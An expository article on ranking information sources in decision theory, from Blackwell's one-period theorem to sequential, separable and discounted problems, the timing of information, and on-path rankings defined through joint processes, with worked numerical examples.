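# Comparing sources of information in dynamic decisions: preferred in advance or preferred at every history

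## What makes one experiment more valuable than another?

The comparison of experiments is a branch of statistics and economic theory that studies when one source of information is more useful than another, whatever the information is for. The statistician David Blackwell developed most of its core theory around 1950. This core theory covers a person who observes one signal and then makes one decision.

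Many choices of information cover more than one period. An investor subscribes to a research service and trades on it for years, and a doctor orders a series of tests and adjusts the treatment after each. Either can rank two sources once, before observing anything, or require the chosen source to remain better after every sequence of signals it may produce. Both rankings build on the one-period theory, but they can disagree, even when the first holds for every decision problem.

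### One signal, one decision

An unknown fact, the *state* θ, determines how well each action turns out. The decision maker starts with a probability for each possible state, and these probabilities are the *prior*, p. An *experiment* f is a rule that fixes the probability f(x | θ) of each signal x in each state. After observing x, the decision maker uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a *posterior*:

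p(θ | x) = p(θ) f(x | θ) / Σ p(θ′) f(x | θ′), with the sum running over all states θ′.

A *decision problem* is a set of actions together with a payoff u(a, θ) for each action a in each state. Write V(p) for the best expected payoff available to someone who holds belief p and has to act now:

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(θ) u(a, θ).

V is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Let p be a weighted average of two beliefs q and r, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The expected payoff at p from the action that is best there is the same weighted average of that action's expected payoffs at q and r. Those payoffs are at most V(q) and V(r), since another action may be better at q or r, so V(p) ≤ λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r).

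The value of an experiment in a given problem is the expected V at the posterior minus V at the prior. The posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their signals, average to the prior because those probabilities cancel the denominators in Bayes' rule. Since V is convex, its average over the posteriors is at least its value at the prior, so an experiment never has negative value.

Philosophers have used that result to explain why anyone should collect evidence. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved it in a note that long went unpublished. Most people cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another early version to a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The result assumes that the information is free and that the decision maker maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Graves (2022), in *The Total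 Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes one of these assumptions by extending Good's argument to people who are not certain of what they learn.

The value of information is never negative, but it can be zero. In what we will call the matching problem, two states are equally likely, and the decision maker receives 1 for naming the true one and 0 otherwise. A signal of accuracy q, which points to the true state with probability q in either state, raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to q, so a signal of accuracy 3/4 is worth 1/4. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) covers the surprising fact that a second, independent draw of the same signal is worth nothing here. If the draws agree, the decision maker keeps the choice she made after the first. If they disagree, the posterior returns to 1/2 and both answers are equally good, so she gains nothing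 by switching.

The cautious problem adds a third action that pays 0.7 for certain. With one draw, the expected payoff is 0.75. With two draws, the decision maker names a state if the draws agree and takes the sure payoff if they don't. The draws agree with probability 5/8, which leaves the decision maker 90 per cent confident in the state named. The expected payoff is then 0.825, so the second draw has become useful. Whether extra information helps depends on the decision it is used for, so a ranking of the experiments themselves has to hold across all decision problems.

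### Blackwell's theorem

One experiment *Blackwell-dominates* another if it is at least as valuable in every one-period decision problem. Checking this directly would mean going through infinitely many problems. Blackwell's theorem replaces the task with a finite one. When states and signals are finite in number, three conditions on experiments f and g are equivalent:

1. f is at least as valuable as g in every decision problem.
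2. g is a *garbling* of f: someone who sees only f's signal can reproduce g's by adding noise that does not depend on the state.
3. The posteriors under f are a mean-preserving spread of those under g: they have the same average and lie further apart.

In symbols, the second condition asks for probabilities γ(y | x), the same in every state, such that

g(y | θ) = Σ γ(y | x) f(x | θ) for every y and θ, with the sum running over f's signals x.

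The theorem took a few years to complete. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the definition of "more informative" from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that an experiment is always more informative than a garbling of it, but could prove the converse only for two states and said the general case was open. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

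If g is a garbling of f, then f is at least as valuable as g, because the owner of f can simulate g. After observing x, the owner draws a fictitious signal y with probability γ(y | x) and does whatever a user of g would do after y. In each state this produces the same actions with the same probabilities, and so the same expected payoff. The owner of f may be able to do better by using x directly. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, base their treatment of repeated decisions on the same simulation argument.

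The other direction is harder to prove, and Liang gives a short version of the argument. Suppose g is not a garbling of f, and let the available actions be reports of g's signals. The patterns of reports, state by state, that an observer of f could generate form a closed and convex set. The pattern that g generates lies outside this set, so a hyperplane separates the two. If the hyperplane's coefficients are the payoffs, a user of g who reports truthfully earns strictly more than any user of f can.

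Under a garbling, the belief someone holds after seeing y is the average of the beliefs they might have held after seeing the underlying x. Averaging pulls beliefs toward the prior, which lowers the expected value of a convex V or leaves it unchanged. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that it is enough to compare posteriors at a single prior that gives every state positive probability.

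Consider a signal of accuracy 3/4 and another of accuracy 2/3. Let the owner of the first pass it on truthfully with probability r and reverse it otherwise. The reported signal is correct with probability

(3/4) r + (1/4)(1 − r) = 1/4 + r/2,

which equals 2/3 when r = 5/6. So the weaker signal is a garbling of the stronger one, and nobody, in any one-period problem, should prefer it. The posteriors fit too. With equally likely states, the weaker signal leaves the favoured state at 2/3, and 2/3 is the average of 3/4 and 1/4 with weights 5/6 and 1/6. The same trick fails in reverse, since raising accuracy from 2/3 to 3/4 would take r = 5/4, which is not a probability.

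Most comparisons are less clear-cut. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 2/5 in state 1 and never in state 0. If it sounds, state 1 is certain, but silence lowers the probability of state 1 only to 3/8. The best expected payoffs in the two problems are as follows.

| What the decision maker observes | Matching problem | Cautious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Signal of accuracy 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
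| Signal of accuracy 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two independent draws, accuracy 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Alarm | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The alarm is worth less than the signal of accuracy 3/4 in the first problem and more in the second, so neither dominates. It is worth more than the signal of accuracy 2/3 in both columns, but it does not dominate that signal either. For someone who can choose only between a bet on state 0 and a sure 0.65, the alarm is worthless, because silence leaves the probability of state 0 at only 5/8. The signal of accuracy 2/3 can raise that probability to 2/3, which is just enough to make the bet worthwhile.

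Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that, with two states, one two-signal experiment dominates another if and only if its two posteriors enclose the other's. With three states, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the ranking. His example is a two-signal experiment in which the first signal has probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three states. It dominates only those two-signal experiments whose middle probability is exactly the average of the outer two. Even reducing noise may not make one experiment dominate another. Renou and Venel recall a pair due to the statistician Erich Lehmann, in which one signal is uniform within 1/3 of an unknown number and the other is uniform within 1/2 of it. Neither dominates the other, although the first is less noisy.

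Even when one signal dominates another, seeing both can be worth more than seeing the dominant one alone. Garbling is a relation between two probability rules, each taken separately. It guarantees that someone could produce the weaker signal from the stronger, but the actual weaker signal may arise differently, a point Liang makes with normally distributed noise. If the earlier signal of accuracy 2/3 is a noisy copy of the one of accuracy 3/4, it is useless to anyone who has seen the more accurate signal. If its errors are independent, seeing both raises the payoff in the cautious problem from 0.75 to about 0.79.

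### Several periods

In 1951 Blackwell considered a statistician who takes k observations and may choose a different experiment for each, based on the results so far. If one available experiment dominates all the others, and repeated observations are independent given the state, then using that experiment all k times is more informative than any other sequence of choices. The ranking becomes more complicated when sources have a pattern over time or when their signals depend on one another.

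A *history* is the sequence of signals observed so far. It is *on-path* if the source being followed can produce it. A *plan* specifies an action for every period and every history. If a decision maker maximises expected utility and her prior and tastes stay fixed, will she ever want to abandon a plan that was best at the outset?

She will not, and the reason is the law of iterated expectations: the expected payoff today is the average of the expected payoffs she will hold later. For a plan π with total payoff U(π), and histories h of some given length,

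E[U(π)] = Σ Pr(h) E[U(π) | h].

Suppose π is best among all plans, but after some on-path history h a different continuation would earn ε more. Consider a new plan that follows π everywhere except after h, where it uses the better continuation. The two plans agree until h, so they reach it with the same probability, and the new plan's expected payoff at the start is higher by Pr(h) × ε. This gain is positive, which contradicts the assumption that π is best. If h had probability zero, the gain would be zero and there would be no contradiction, so the argument covers only on-path histories.

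Preferences are *dynamically consistent* if a plan judged best in advance is still judged best at every history it reaches. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) states the standard assumptions behind this property, Bayesian updating and unchanged attitudes to risk, and notes that it allows people to find the best plan by working backwards from the last decision. Hanany and Klibanoff regard dynamic consistency as the main justification for updating by Bayes' rule.

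Dynamic consistency is closely linked to the value of free information. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, splits consistency into two directions. One requires that if someone prefers one option to another after learning that an event occurred, and the two options differ only if it occurs, then she already had that preference before learning. For a broad class of preferences, he proves that this direction holds exactly when free information is never harmful. If someone expects that learning a fact would lead her to make a choice she now considers bad, she has a reason not to learn it. She has no such reason if she maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, but changing tastes or other decision rules can give her one.

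The proof of consistency requires that the decision maker could have chosen the improved plan at the start. This is usually true when she chooses actions, but it may not be when she chooses a source. In the basic model of Renou and Venel, for instance, she picks one of two sources before the first signal and cannot revise that choice. Her plans can respond to the signals of the source she picked, but she cannot plan to switch to the other source later.

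Suppose she faces the cautious problem once in each of two periods and adds up the payoffs. Source A provides one signal, of accuracy 3/4, in the first period. Source B provides one signal, of accuracy 2/3, in the second period, with errors independent of A's. A yields 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 and B yields 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40, so she picks A. Once A's signal has arrived, A provides no more information, but B's signal would raise her second payoff from 0.75 to about 0.79, so she now wants to switch to B.

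She has not been inconsistent. Her plan for using A is still the best plan for using A, and if the original list had included "A first, then B", she would have picked it from the start, for a total of about 1.54. Dynamic consistency ensures that she keeps to a plan that was best among *all* plans, including those that change source, but she may still abandon a source she chose when changing was not an option.

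## How are sources ranked before anything is observed?

A decision maker who must choose one source before seeing any signals, and keep it to the end, needs an *ex-ante ranking*. A *source* is an experiment that delivers signals over several periods. Source f delivers x₁, x₂ and so on, and source g delivers y₁, y₂ and so on. Source f *beats* g in a class of decision problems if, in every problem of that class, the decision maker can earn at least as much with the best plan for using f as with the best plan for using g.

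With one period, the natural class to compare sources over is all decision problems, and Blackwell's theorem gives the ranking. With several periods, there is more than one candidate class, because problems differ in how an action in one period affects payoffs in another. Statisticians and economists have worked out the ranking for three classes.

| Class of problems | Total payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
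| Sequential | Any function u(a₁, …, a_T, θ) of the whole series of actions | Paying a fee to postpone a decision |
| Separable | u₁(a₁, θ) + … + u_T(a_T, θ) | A different bet in each period |
| Discounted, with fixed weights | δ₁u(a₁, θ) + … + δ_T u(a_T, θ) | The same bet in every period |

The *discount weights* δ₁, …, δ_T are non-negative and sum to one. They may shrink by a constant factor each period, be equal, or be zero in all but one period. In all three classes, the state stays fixed and the decision maker's actions don't affect the signals. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) studies repeated sampling, where her actions do affect the signals because she chooses when to stop.

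Every discounted problem is separable, and every separable problem is sequential. A larger class is more likely to contain a problem in which g is better than f, so f ranks above the fewest other sources when the class includes all sequential problems.

### Simulating a source in real time

Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, found the condition for all sequential problems. Source f beats g if and only if someone who watches f can produce g's signals as she goes along. When x₁ arrives, she draws a fictitious y₁ with probability γ₁(y₁ | x₁). When x₂ arrives, she draws y₂ with a probability that may depend on x₁, x₂ and the y₁ she has already drawn, and so on. The probabilities must be the same in every state. For two periods the condition is

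g(y₁, y₂ | θ) = Σ γ₁(y₁ | x₁) γ₂(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁) f(x₁, x₂ | θ) for every y₁, y₂ and θ,

with the sum running over all pairs x₁, x₂. The name for this is an *adapted garbling*. De Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, arrives at it by extending a short proof of the one-period theorem to information that comes in over time.

Sources A and B from the previous section are easy to rank. A delivers a signal of accuracy 3/4 in period 1, and B delivers one of accuracy 2/3 in period 2. A's owner can reproduce B by leaving her signal unused in period 1, then reversing it with probability 1/6 in period 2. A is therefore at least as good as B in every sequential problem. If A's signal came in period 2 and B's in period 1, this method would fail because A's owner would need her signal before it arrived.

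An adapted garbling is sufficient for the same reason that an ordinary garbling is sufficient in one period. In each period, the owner of f takes the action that a user of g would take after the fictitious history. In each state, the sequence of actions then has the same probabilities as under g. The argument works however the payoff links the periods.

An adapted garbling is also necessary, by the same separating-hyperplane argument as for one period. The action in each period is now a report of one of g's signals, and the payoff depends on the full series of reports. The patterns of reports that an owner of f could generate still form a convex set, because she can toss a coin at the start to choose between two ways of reporting. If no adapted garbling exists, g's pattern lies outside this set, so an owner of g earns more than an owner of f under some payoffs.

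The condition is demanding and hard to check because the owner of f cannot take back a fictitious signal. She has acted on y₁, so y₂ has to fit the y₁ she drew, even if x₂ makes her wish she had drawn another. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, call the condition "relatively impenetrable", because nobody can break it down into a list of one-period comparisons. They had complained earlier, in *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (2024), that the order ranks few sources and is difficult to express in terms of how beliefs develop. Both complaints are reasons to look at narrower classes of problems.

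### Comparing sources period by period

In a separable problem, the payoff in each period depends only on that period's action and the state. The decision maker can therefore treat each period as a separate one-period problem, in which her experiment consists of all the signals she has received so far. Let fᵗ denote the one-period experiment that delivers f's first t signals at once, and define gᵗ similarly. Then f is at least as good as g in every separable problem if and only if fᵗ Blackwell-dominates gᵗ for every t.

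The proof has two steps. If fᵗ dominates gᵗ in every period, f is worth at least as much as g in each period, and therefore in total. If the dominance fails in some period t, there is a one-period problem in which gᵗ is worth more than fᵗ. When that is the problem in period t and the payoffs in all other periods are zero, g is worth more overall.

Renou and Venel state the condition with garblings, one for each period. Whitmeyer and Williams state it with posteriors, requiring those under f to be a mean-preserving spread of those under g in every period. The comparison covers all signals received so far, so a source can dominate in a period when it delivers nothing. For example, source A delivers nothing in period 2, but its one signal is still better than everything B has delivered by then.

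Here each period may have its own garbling, and the garblings need not be consistent with one another. The owner of f may simulate one history of g's signals in period 1 and an unrelated one in period 2, and in a separable problem this inconsistency does not lower the owner's payoff.

### When the worse signal should come first

The two conditions differ in a case that Greenshtein described as "simple and surprising". A decision maker will see two signals with independent errors, one better than the other. She prefers to see the better one first in every separable problem, but not in every sequential problem.

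Whitmeyer and Williams give a numerical version. The state is left or right, and the prior probability of right is 4/5. One signal has accuracy 3/4 and the other has accuracy 2/3. Source f delivers the more accurate signal first, and source g delivers the less accurate one first. In period 1, f is more informative. By period 2, both sources have delivered the same two signals, so f dominates g period by period.

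The decision maker chooses L or R once, either in period 1 or, at a cost c, in period 2. If she believes that the state is right with probability q, her expected payoff is q from R and 1 − q/10 from L. Choosing R by mistake lowers her payoff by 1, while choosing L by mistake lowers it by only 0.1, so R is better only when q is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

If both signals point right, q rises to 24/25. If only the better one points right, q is 6/7, and if only the worse one does, q is 8/11. If both point left, q falls to 2/5. So when she sees both signals, she chooses R only if both point right.

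If the first signal points left, no second signal would lead her to choose R, so she chooses L immediately to save the cost. If the first signal points right, the second could change her choice. Seeing it is worth 4/195 to her under f and 7/180 under g, so she waits under both f and g as long as c is below 4/195 (about 0.02).

Her final choice is therefore the same under both sources, whatever the two signals turn out to be, and so is her expected payoff before costs, 283/300. The only difference is how often she pays c. Right is the more likely state, so the more accurate signal points right more often, with probability (4/5)(3/4) + (1/5)(1/4) = 13/20, compared with (4/5)(2/3) + (1/5)(1/3) = 3/5 for the less accurate one. With c = 0.02, f earns about 0.9303 and g about 0.9313. The gap is small, but the ranking fails if g earns more in even one problem.

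To avoid the extra cost, the owner of f could imitate a user of g in period 1, but she would have trouble doing so in period 2. In period 1, she can reverse her better signal with probability 1/6 to get a fictitious signal of accuracy 2/3, and acting on it she would wait with probability 3/5. In period 2, a user of g receives a fresh signal of accuracy 3/4, but the owner of f has already used part of hers.

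Suppose the fictitious signal pointed right. Her actual better signal then points right with probability 15/16 if the state is right and 5/8 if it is left, so when it points right, it favours right by only 3 to 2. A fresh signal of accuracy 3/4 would point right with probability 3/4 in the right state, and would favour right by 3 to 1 when it did. She can reach odds of 3 to 1 only if her better signal and the newly arrived worse one both point right. In the right state this happens with probability (15/16)(2/3) = 5/8, which is less than 3/4, so no adapted garbling exists.

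Greenshtein used no prior and compared expected losses in each state separately. With losses of 1 and 1/10 for mistakes and 1/100 for the second look, he found that only five deterministic procedures are worth considering in the better-first order, and that no random mixture of them matches the worse-first procedure in both states.

#### Exceptions and a wider version

In some familiar settings, the better signal can safely come first. Suppose the state is an unknown number, and both signals are normally distributed around it, the better one with variance 1 and the worse one with variance 2. The average of two independent signals with variance 2 has variance 1, so the better signal is as informative as two independent copies of the worse one. Someone who sees the better signal first can split it into two such copies, act on one in period 1, and keep the other for period 2. In period 2 she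 is then in the same position as someone who saw the worse signal first.

Greenshtein proves that when two independent signals are both observed, seeing the better one first beats seeing the worse one first in all sequential problems exactly when the better signal is equivalent to the worse one plus an independent extra signal. A signal of accuracy 3/4 can't be split this way into a signal of accuracy 2/3 and an extra one. The first multiplies the odds of the state by 3 or 1/3, and the second multiplies them by 2 or 1/2. If an extra signal multiplied them by k, then 2k and k/2 would each have to equal 3 or 1/3, and no k satisfies both conditions.

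He also gives a broader condition under which period-by-period dominance is enough. Suppose that in each period a statistic summarises f's signals so far, and that this statistic is *boundedly complete*, meaning that the only bounded function of it that averages to zero in every state is zero itself. Then only one garbling of the statistic can produce gᵗ, so the garblings for different periods must agree, and together they form an adapted garbling. Linear regression with normal errors meets this condition, and so do other exponential families when the unknown parameter can vary freely over some open region. The left-right example does not, because two states are too few to determine a unique garbling of four possible pairs of signals.

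The reversal depends on a link between periods, in which acting early removes the later choice. Renou and Venel restore such links in discounted problems, where the total payoff is a weighted sum, by letting earlier actions limit which actions are available later. With this change alone, f again has to beat g in all sequential problems, including those with such constraints. In their proof, each action is a report of g's entire history so far, and each report has to extend the previous one, so the owner of f can no longer start a new simulation every period. Someone whose investments today restrict her investments tomorrow should therefore use the adapted condition, even if her total payoff is a weighted sum.

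### Repeating the same problem

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked period by period because one gives information sooner and the other gives more of it. If g gives a hint today and f gives the full answer next week, a person who cares only about today prefers g and one who cares only about next week prefers f, so neither source is better in all separable problems. But someone who faces the same decision today and next week, and cares about both, may still be able to rank them.

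Fix the discount weights and let the decision maker face the same one-period problem, with payoff u(a, θ), in every period. In state θ, her expected total payoff is

Σ δₜ E[u(aₜ, θ)] = Σ u(a, θ) × (Σ δₜ Pr(aₜ = a | θ)),

where the sums over t run over periods and the other sum on the right runs over actions. The term in brackets is the discounted probability of action a. Her payoff depends on her plan only through these probabilities, and it makes no difference in which period each action occurs.

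A one-period problem can replace the discounted one. In it, a period t is drawn with probability δₜ, and the decision maker learns t, sees f's first t signals and acts once. Any plan for the original problem also works in this lottery and earns the same expected payoff. The lottery is an ordinary one-period experiment, the *mixture* Σ δₜfᵗ. By Blackwell's theorem, f beats g in all discounted problems with these weights if and only if f's mixture Blackwell-dominates g's.

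Renou and Venel call this condition δ-sufficiency. Whitmeyer and Williams prove the equivalent result for posteriors. The expected payoff in each period is the average of V over that period's posteriors, where V(p) is the best payoff available at belief p. Because V is the same in every period, the distributions of posteriors can be averaged across periods using the discount weights. The averaged distribution under f must be a mean-preserving spread of the one under g.

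#### A late answer against an early hint

In Renou and Venel's main example, there are two states and two periods with equal weights. Source f reveals nothing in period 1 and reveals the state in period 2. Source g gives one signal with accuracy 7/12 in period 1 and nothing in period 2. Neither source dominates the other period by period, because g is more informative in period 1 and f is more informative in period 2.

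With equally likely states, the averaged posteriors look like this:

| Probability of the first state | 0 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under f | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Weight under g | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The posteriors under f are a mean-preserving spread of those under g. To see that g is a garbling of f, suppose someone holding f's mixture wants to imitate g. Half the time she knows nothing and tosses a coin. The other half she knows the state and reports it truthfully with probability 2/3. Her report is right with probability (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(2/3) = 7/12. So f is better than g in every problem faced twice with equal weights. In the matching problem, which pays 1 for naming the true state, f earns 0.75 on average and g about 0.58.

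The result depends little on equal weights. If period 2 has weight δ₂, truthful reporting makes her imitation right with probability (1 + δ₂)/2, which is at least 7/12 whenever δ₂ is at least 1/6. Even someone who gives period 2 only a sixth of the total weight should therefore choose f, whatever the decision. If the weight is positive but below 1/6, the two sources are not comparable, because g is better for the matching problem and f is still better for a problem in which only certainty is useful.

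The accuracy of the early signal matters more. With equal weights, f beats an early signal of any accuracy up to 3/4, but this ranking no longer holds above 3/4.

A source can also have a disadvantage that no choice of weights removes. Renou and Venel find that when f and g each deliver two independent signals, the second no more accurate than the first, f can beat g only if f's first signal is at least as accurate as g's. This follows from the matching problem with equally likely states, where such a second signal never gives a reason to change the answer, so the expected payoff from each source in both periods equals the accuracy of its first signal.

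The reduction to one period also works when the state changes over time, provided that each period's payoff depends on that period's state. The imitation then has to reproduce the discounted probability of every combination of state and action. The reduction stops working in this simple form when actions affect what the decision maker learns, because every simulated action then changes the signals that follow. A shop, for example, might learn about demand only at the prices it sets. Renou and Venel still obtain a condition for this case, but it has to hold for every way in which actions might affect the information.

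### Patience

A ranking that depends on exact discount weights is hard to use, because people rarely know their own weights and advisers rarely know their clients'. A ranking that held over a range of weights would be more useful.

If f beats g at two sets of weights, it also beats g at any average of the two, because f's advantage in a given problem is a weighted sum of its advantages in the separate periods and is therefore linear in the weights. Every set of weights is an average of those that put all the weight on a single period, so f beats g in discounted problems at *all* weights exactly when it dominates g period by period. Renou and Venel note this equivalence.

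Requiring one source to be better for everyone is demanding, because it includes a person who cares only about period 2. Suppose f reveals the state in period 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, while g reveals it in period 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never. Neither dominates period by period, because f is more informative in period 1 and g is more informative in period 2. But if a person's weights do not rise over time, g loses at least half its value by starting late, so f beats g in every such discounted problem.

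With two periods, becoming more patient means moving weight from period 1 to period 2, so if f beats g for both a patient and an impatient person, it also beats g for everyone whose patience is between theirs. Renou and Venel construct an example with three periods in which this fails. In one version, f reveals the state in period 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise in period 3, while g reveals it in period 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never.

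At any time, each source has either revealed the state or left the decision maker at her prior. A single number, the weighted probability that she knows the state, is therefore enough to rank the two sources in every problem.

| Discount factor | Weights | Under f | Under g | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.010 | 0 | f |
| 1/2 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.151 | 0.171 | g |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.340 | 0.267 | f |

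The most impatient and the most patient person both choose f, the first for its small chance of an immediate answer and the second because the answer is sure to come. Someone in between prefers g because they put enough weight on period 2 and too little on period 3 to wait for f. Their weights are not an average of the other two people's, since any such average would give periods 2 and 3 equal weight. So even if the most and least patient members of a group prefer the same source, the rest may not.

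### The date on which information arrives

These examples all depend on timing, which Whitmeyer and Williams study on its own. They fix one signal, of any kind, and let it arrive at a random date, so two sources differ only in the distribution of that date.

In separable problems, source f is better than source g if and only if, at every date, the signal is at least as likely to have arrived under f as under g. The condition must hold at every date because someone who does not know which periods will matter cannot offset a delay in one with a gain in another. As a result, separable problems in general favour neither a risky arrival date nor a safe one.

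In discounted problems, where the weights never rise from one period to the next, f beats g if its arrival date is a mean-preserving spread of g's, meaning that it has the same average but is more spread out. With weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, for example, a signal that is certain to arrive in period 2 leaves the decision maker informed for 3/7 of the total weight. A signal that arrives in period 1 or period 3 with equal probability leaves her informed for (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(1/7) = 4/7 on average.

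This happens because information is useful from the moment it arrives until the end. If it arrives in period t + 1 instead of period t, she loses its use only in period t, which has weight δₜ. If the weights fall over time, each further period of delay does less harm than the one before, so the chance of getting the signal early outweighs the risk of getting it late. With equal weights she is indifferent, and with rising weights she prefers the sure date.

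Economists already knew that people who discount at a constant rate should like risk in the date of a cash prize. Whitmeyer and Williams point out that the result for information is different. A prize paid in period t is worth δₜ, so people like risk in its date only if the weights are convex, falling quickly at first and more slowly later. For people to like risk in the date of a signal, it is enough that the weights never rise. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a prize in period 2 is worth 0.35, and one in period 1 or 3 with equal probability is worth 0.325, so this person avoids risk in the date of a prize. A signal in period 2 is useful in periods 2 and 3, which carry 0.60 of the total weight. One in period 1 or 3 with equal probability is useful for 0.625 of the weight on average, so the same person seeks risk in the date of a signal.

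A signal may also never arrive. Renou and Venel consider this case with two periods. If f delivers the signal in period 1 with probability α₁ and in period 2 with probability α₂, and g with probabilities β₁ and β₂, then f beats g exactly when α₁ + δ₂α₂ ≥ β₁ + δ₂β₂. They also let the decision maker's first action change the probability that the signal arrives in period 2. The inequality must then hold for every value of that probability she could bring about.

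A preference for timing risk also affects which learning process is best when the decision maker can design it. *Time preference and information acquisition* (2018) holds fixed what she will eventually learn and studies the best way for her to learn it over time. If her discounting makes her like risk in the decision date, the best process gives her no information until a sudden breakthrough at a random time, because this makes the date as risky as possible.

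Whether people have such a taste is less clear, at least for money. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which subjects made five choices between rewards with uncertain dates. Only 2.9 per cent chose the riskier date every time, 12.4 per cent avoided it every time, and the rest did some of each. Standard discounting predicts that everyone would choose the riskier date every time. But the experiment tested only the timing of rewards, and by the argument above a person can dislike risk about when a reward arrives and still welcome risk about when information arrives.

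## What does it mean to prefer a source at every history?

Suppose two sources, f and g, each deliver a signal of accuracy 3/4 in period 1 and repeat it in period 2. Their signals have the same probabilities in every state, so the sources tie under every ex-ante ranking. After one period with f, would a decision maker want to switch to g for period 2?

The answer depends on how the two sources are related. Source g offers her new information if its errors are independent of f's, but none if it always sends the same signal as f. She can't tell which case she is in from separate descriptions of f and g, however complete.

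Suppose the states H and L are equally likely and each signal is either high or low. In each period she can take a bet that pays 1 in state H and loses 4 in state L, or decline it and get 0. She accepts only if her belief in H is at least 4/5. A high signal from f raises her belief only to 3/4, so she declines. In period 2, f gives the same signal again, so she declines again, and staying with f is worth 0.

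If she changes to an independent g, its signal is also high with probability (3/4)(3/4) + (1/4)(1/4) = 5/8. Two high signals raise her belief to 9/10, which makes the bet worth 9/10 − 4/10 = 1/2. If g's signal is low, her belief falls back to 1/2 and she declines the bet. Changing is therefore worth (5/8)(1/2) = 5/16. If g is a copy of f, changing is worth nothing.

Other relationships are possible. Let c be the probability that both sources are right, and suppose it is the same in both states. Since each source is right with probability 3/4, c can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4.

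| Probability c that both are right | Relationship | Belief in H after two high signals | Value of changing to g after a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Never both wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
| 9/16 | Independent errors | 9/10 | 5/16 |
| 7/10 | Errors mostly shared | 7/9 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Copies | 3/4 | 0 |

In the third row, changing is worth nothing for this bet. But if the loss in state L were 3.25 instead of 4, she would decline at a belief of 3/4 and accept at 7/9, and changing would be worth 0.05. A ranking that has to hold for every decision problem must take this into account. After a high signal from f, g's signal is high with probability 4c/3 in state H and 4c − 2 in state L. It is uninformative only if these probabilities are equal, which requires c = 3/4. So f remains at least as good as g after f's first signal only if g is an exact copy of f.

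### The joint process

A *joint process*, or coupling, gives the probability of every combination of signals from both sources in each state. Summing over the signals of either source, f or g, gives back the other. Many joint processes fit the same pair of sources. The ex-ante ranking is the same for all of these processes because the decision maker sees only one source from beginning to end.

This affects what someone has to know to apply each ranking. The ex-ante ranking requires only separate track records showing how often each source was right, and when. Ranking the sources at every history also requires knowing how often they were wrong together, which takes records of both on the same cases. Two newspapers may have equally good records whether they print the same agency report or send their own reporters, but a reader of one gains more from the other if each sends its own.

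### What each source still has to offer

Write xᵗ for the first t signals of f. After this history, the *continuation experiment* f[xᵗ] gives the probabilities of f's remaining signals in each state:

f[xᵗ](xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | θ) = f(x₁, …, x_T | θ) / fᵗ(xᵗ | θ).

The continuation experiment g[xᵗ] does the same for g's remaining signals, but also after the history xᵗ of *f's* signals:

g[xᵗ](yₜ₊₁, …, y_T | θ) = Pr(xᵗ, yₜ₊₁, …, y_T | θ) / fᵗ(xᵗ | θ).

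The probability in the numerator comes from the joint process, so g[xᵗ] depends on how the sources are related, while f[xᵗ] does not. In the example, f[high] produces "high" for certain in both states. If the sources' errors are independent, g[high] is a signal of accuracy 3/4. If the sources are copies, g[high] also produces "high" for certain in both states.

Both formulas divide by the probability of xᵗ, so they are defined only for states that could have produced this history. The comparison covers only these *surviving states*. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. Source f announces in period 1 whether the state is C, and source g announces the same thing in period 2. Once f has ruled out C, g's announcement will be the same in both surviving states, so it has no value, although it would have had value at the start.

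The discount weights need adjusting as well. Payoffs from past periods are the same whichever source she uses from now on, so their weights drop out. Dividing each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights makes them add up to one again:

δₛ / (δₜ₊₁ + … + δ_T) for each later period s.

For example, weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become 2/3 and 1/3 after one period, and 1 after two. If no weight remains, there is nothing left to compare. Someone who discounts at a constant rate over an infinite horizon has the same adjusted weights at every date.

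### The definition and the theorem

Renou and Venel call f *sequentially most valuable*, for a given joint process, if the following holds at the start and after every history xᵗ that f can produce. Take any one-period decision problem, repeated in all remaining periods, and any plan for using g from now on. There must be a plan for using f from now on that earns at least as much in every surviving state:

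Σ δₛ E[u(aₛ, θ)] under g ≤ Σ δₛ E[u(aₛ, θ)] under f,

with both sums running over the remaining periods, and both expectations conditional on xᵗ. This is their Definition 3, and it is the *on-path ranking*. Because the inequality must hold in each surviving state separately, nobody needs a prior to apply it.

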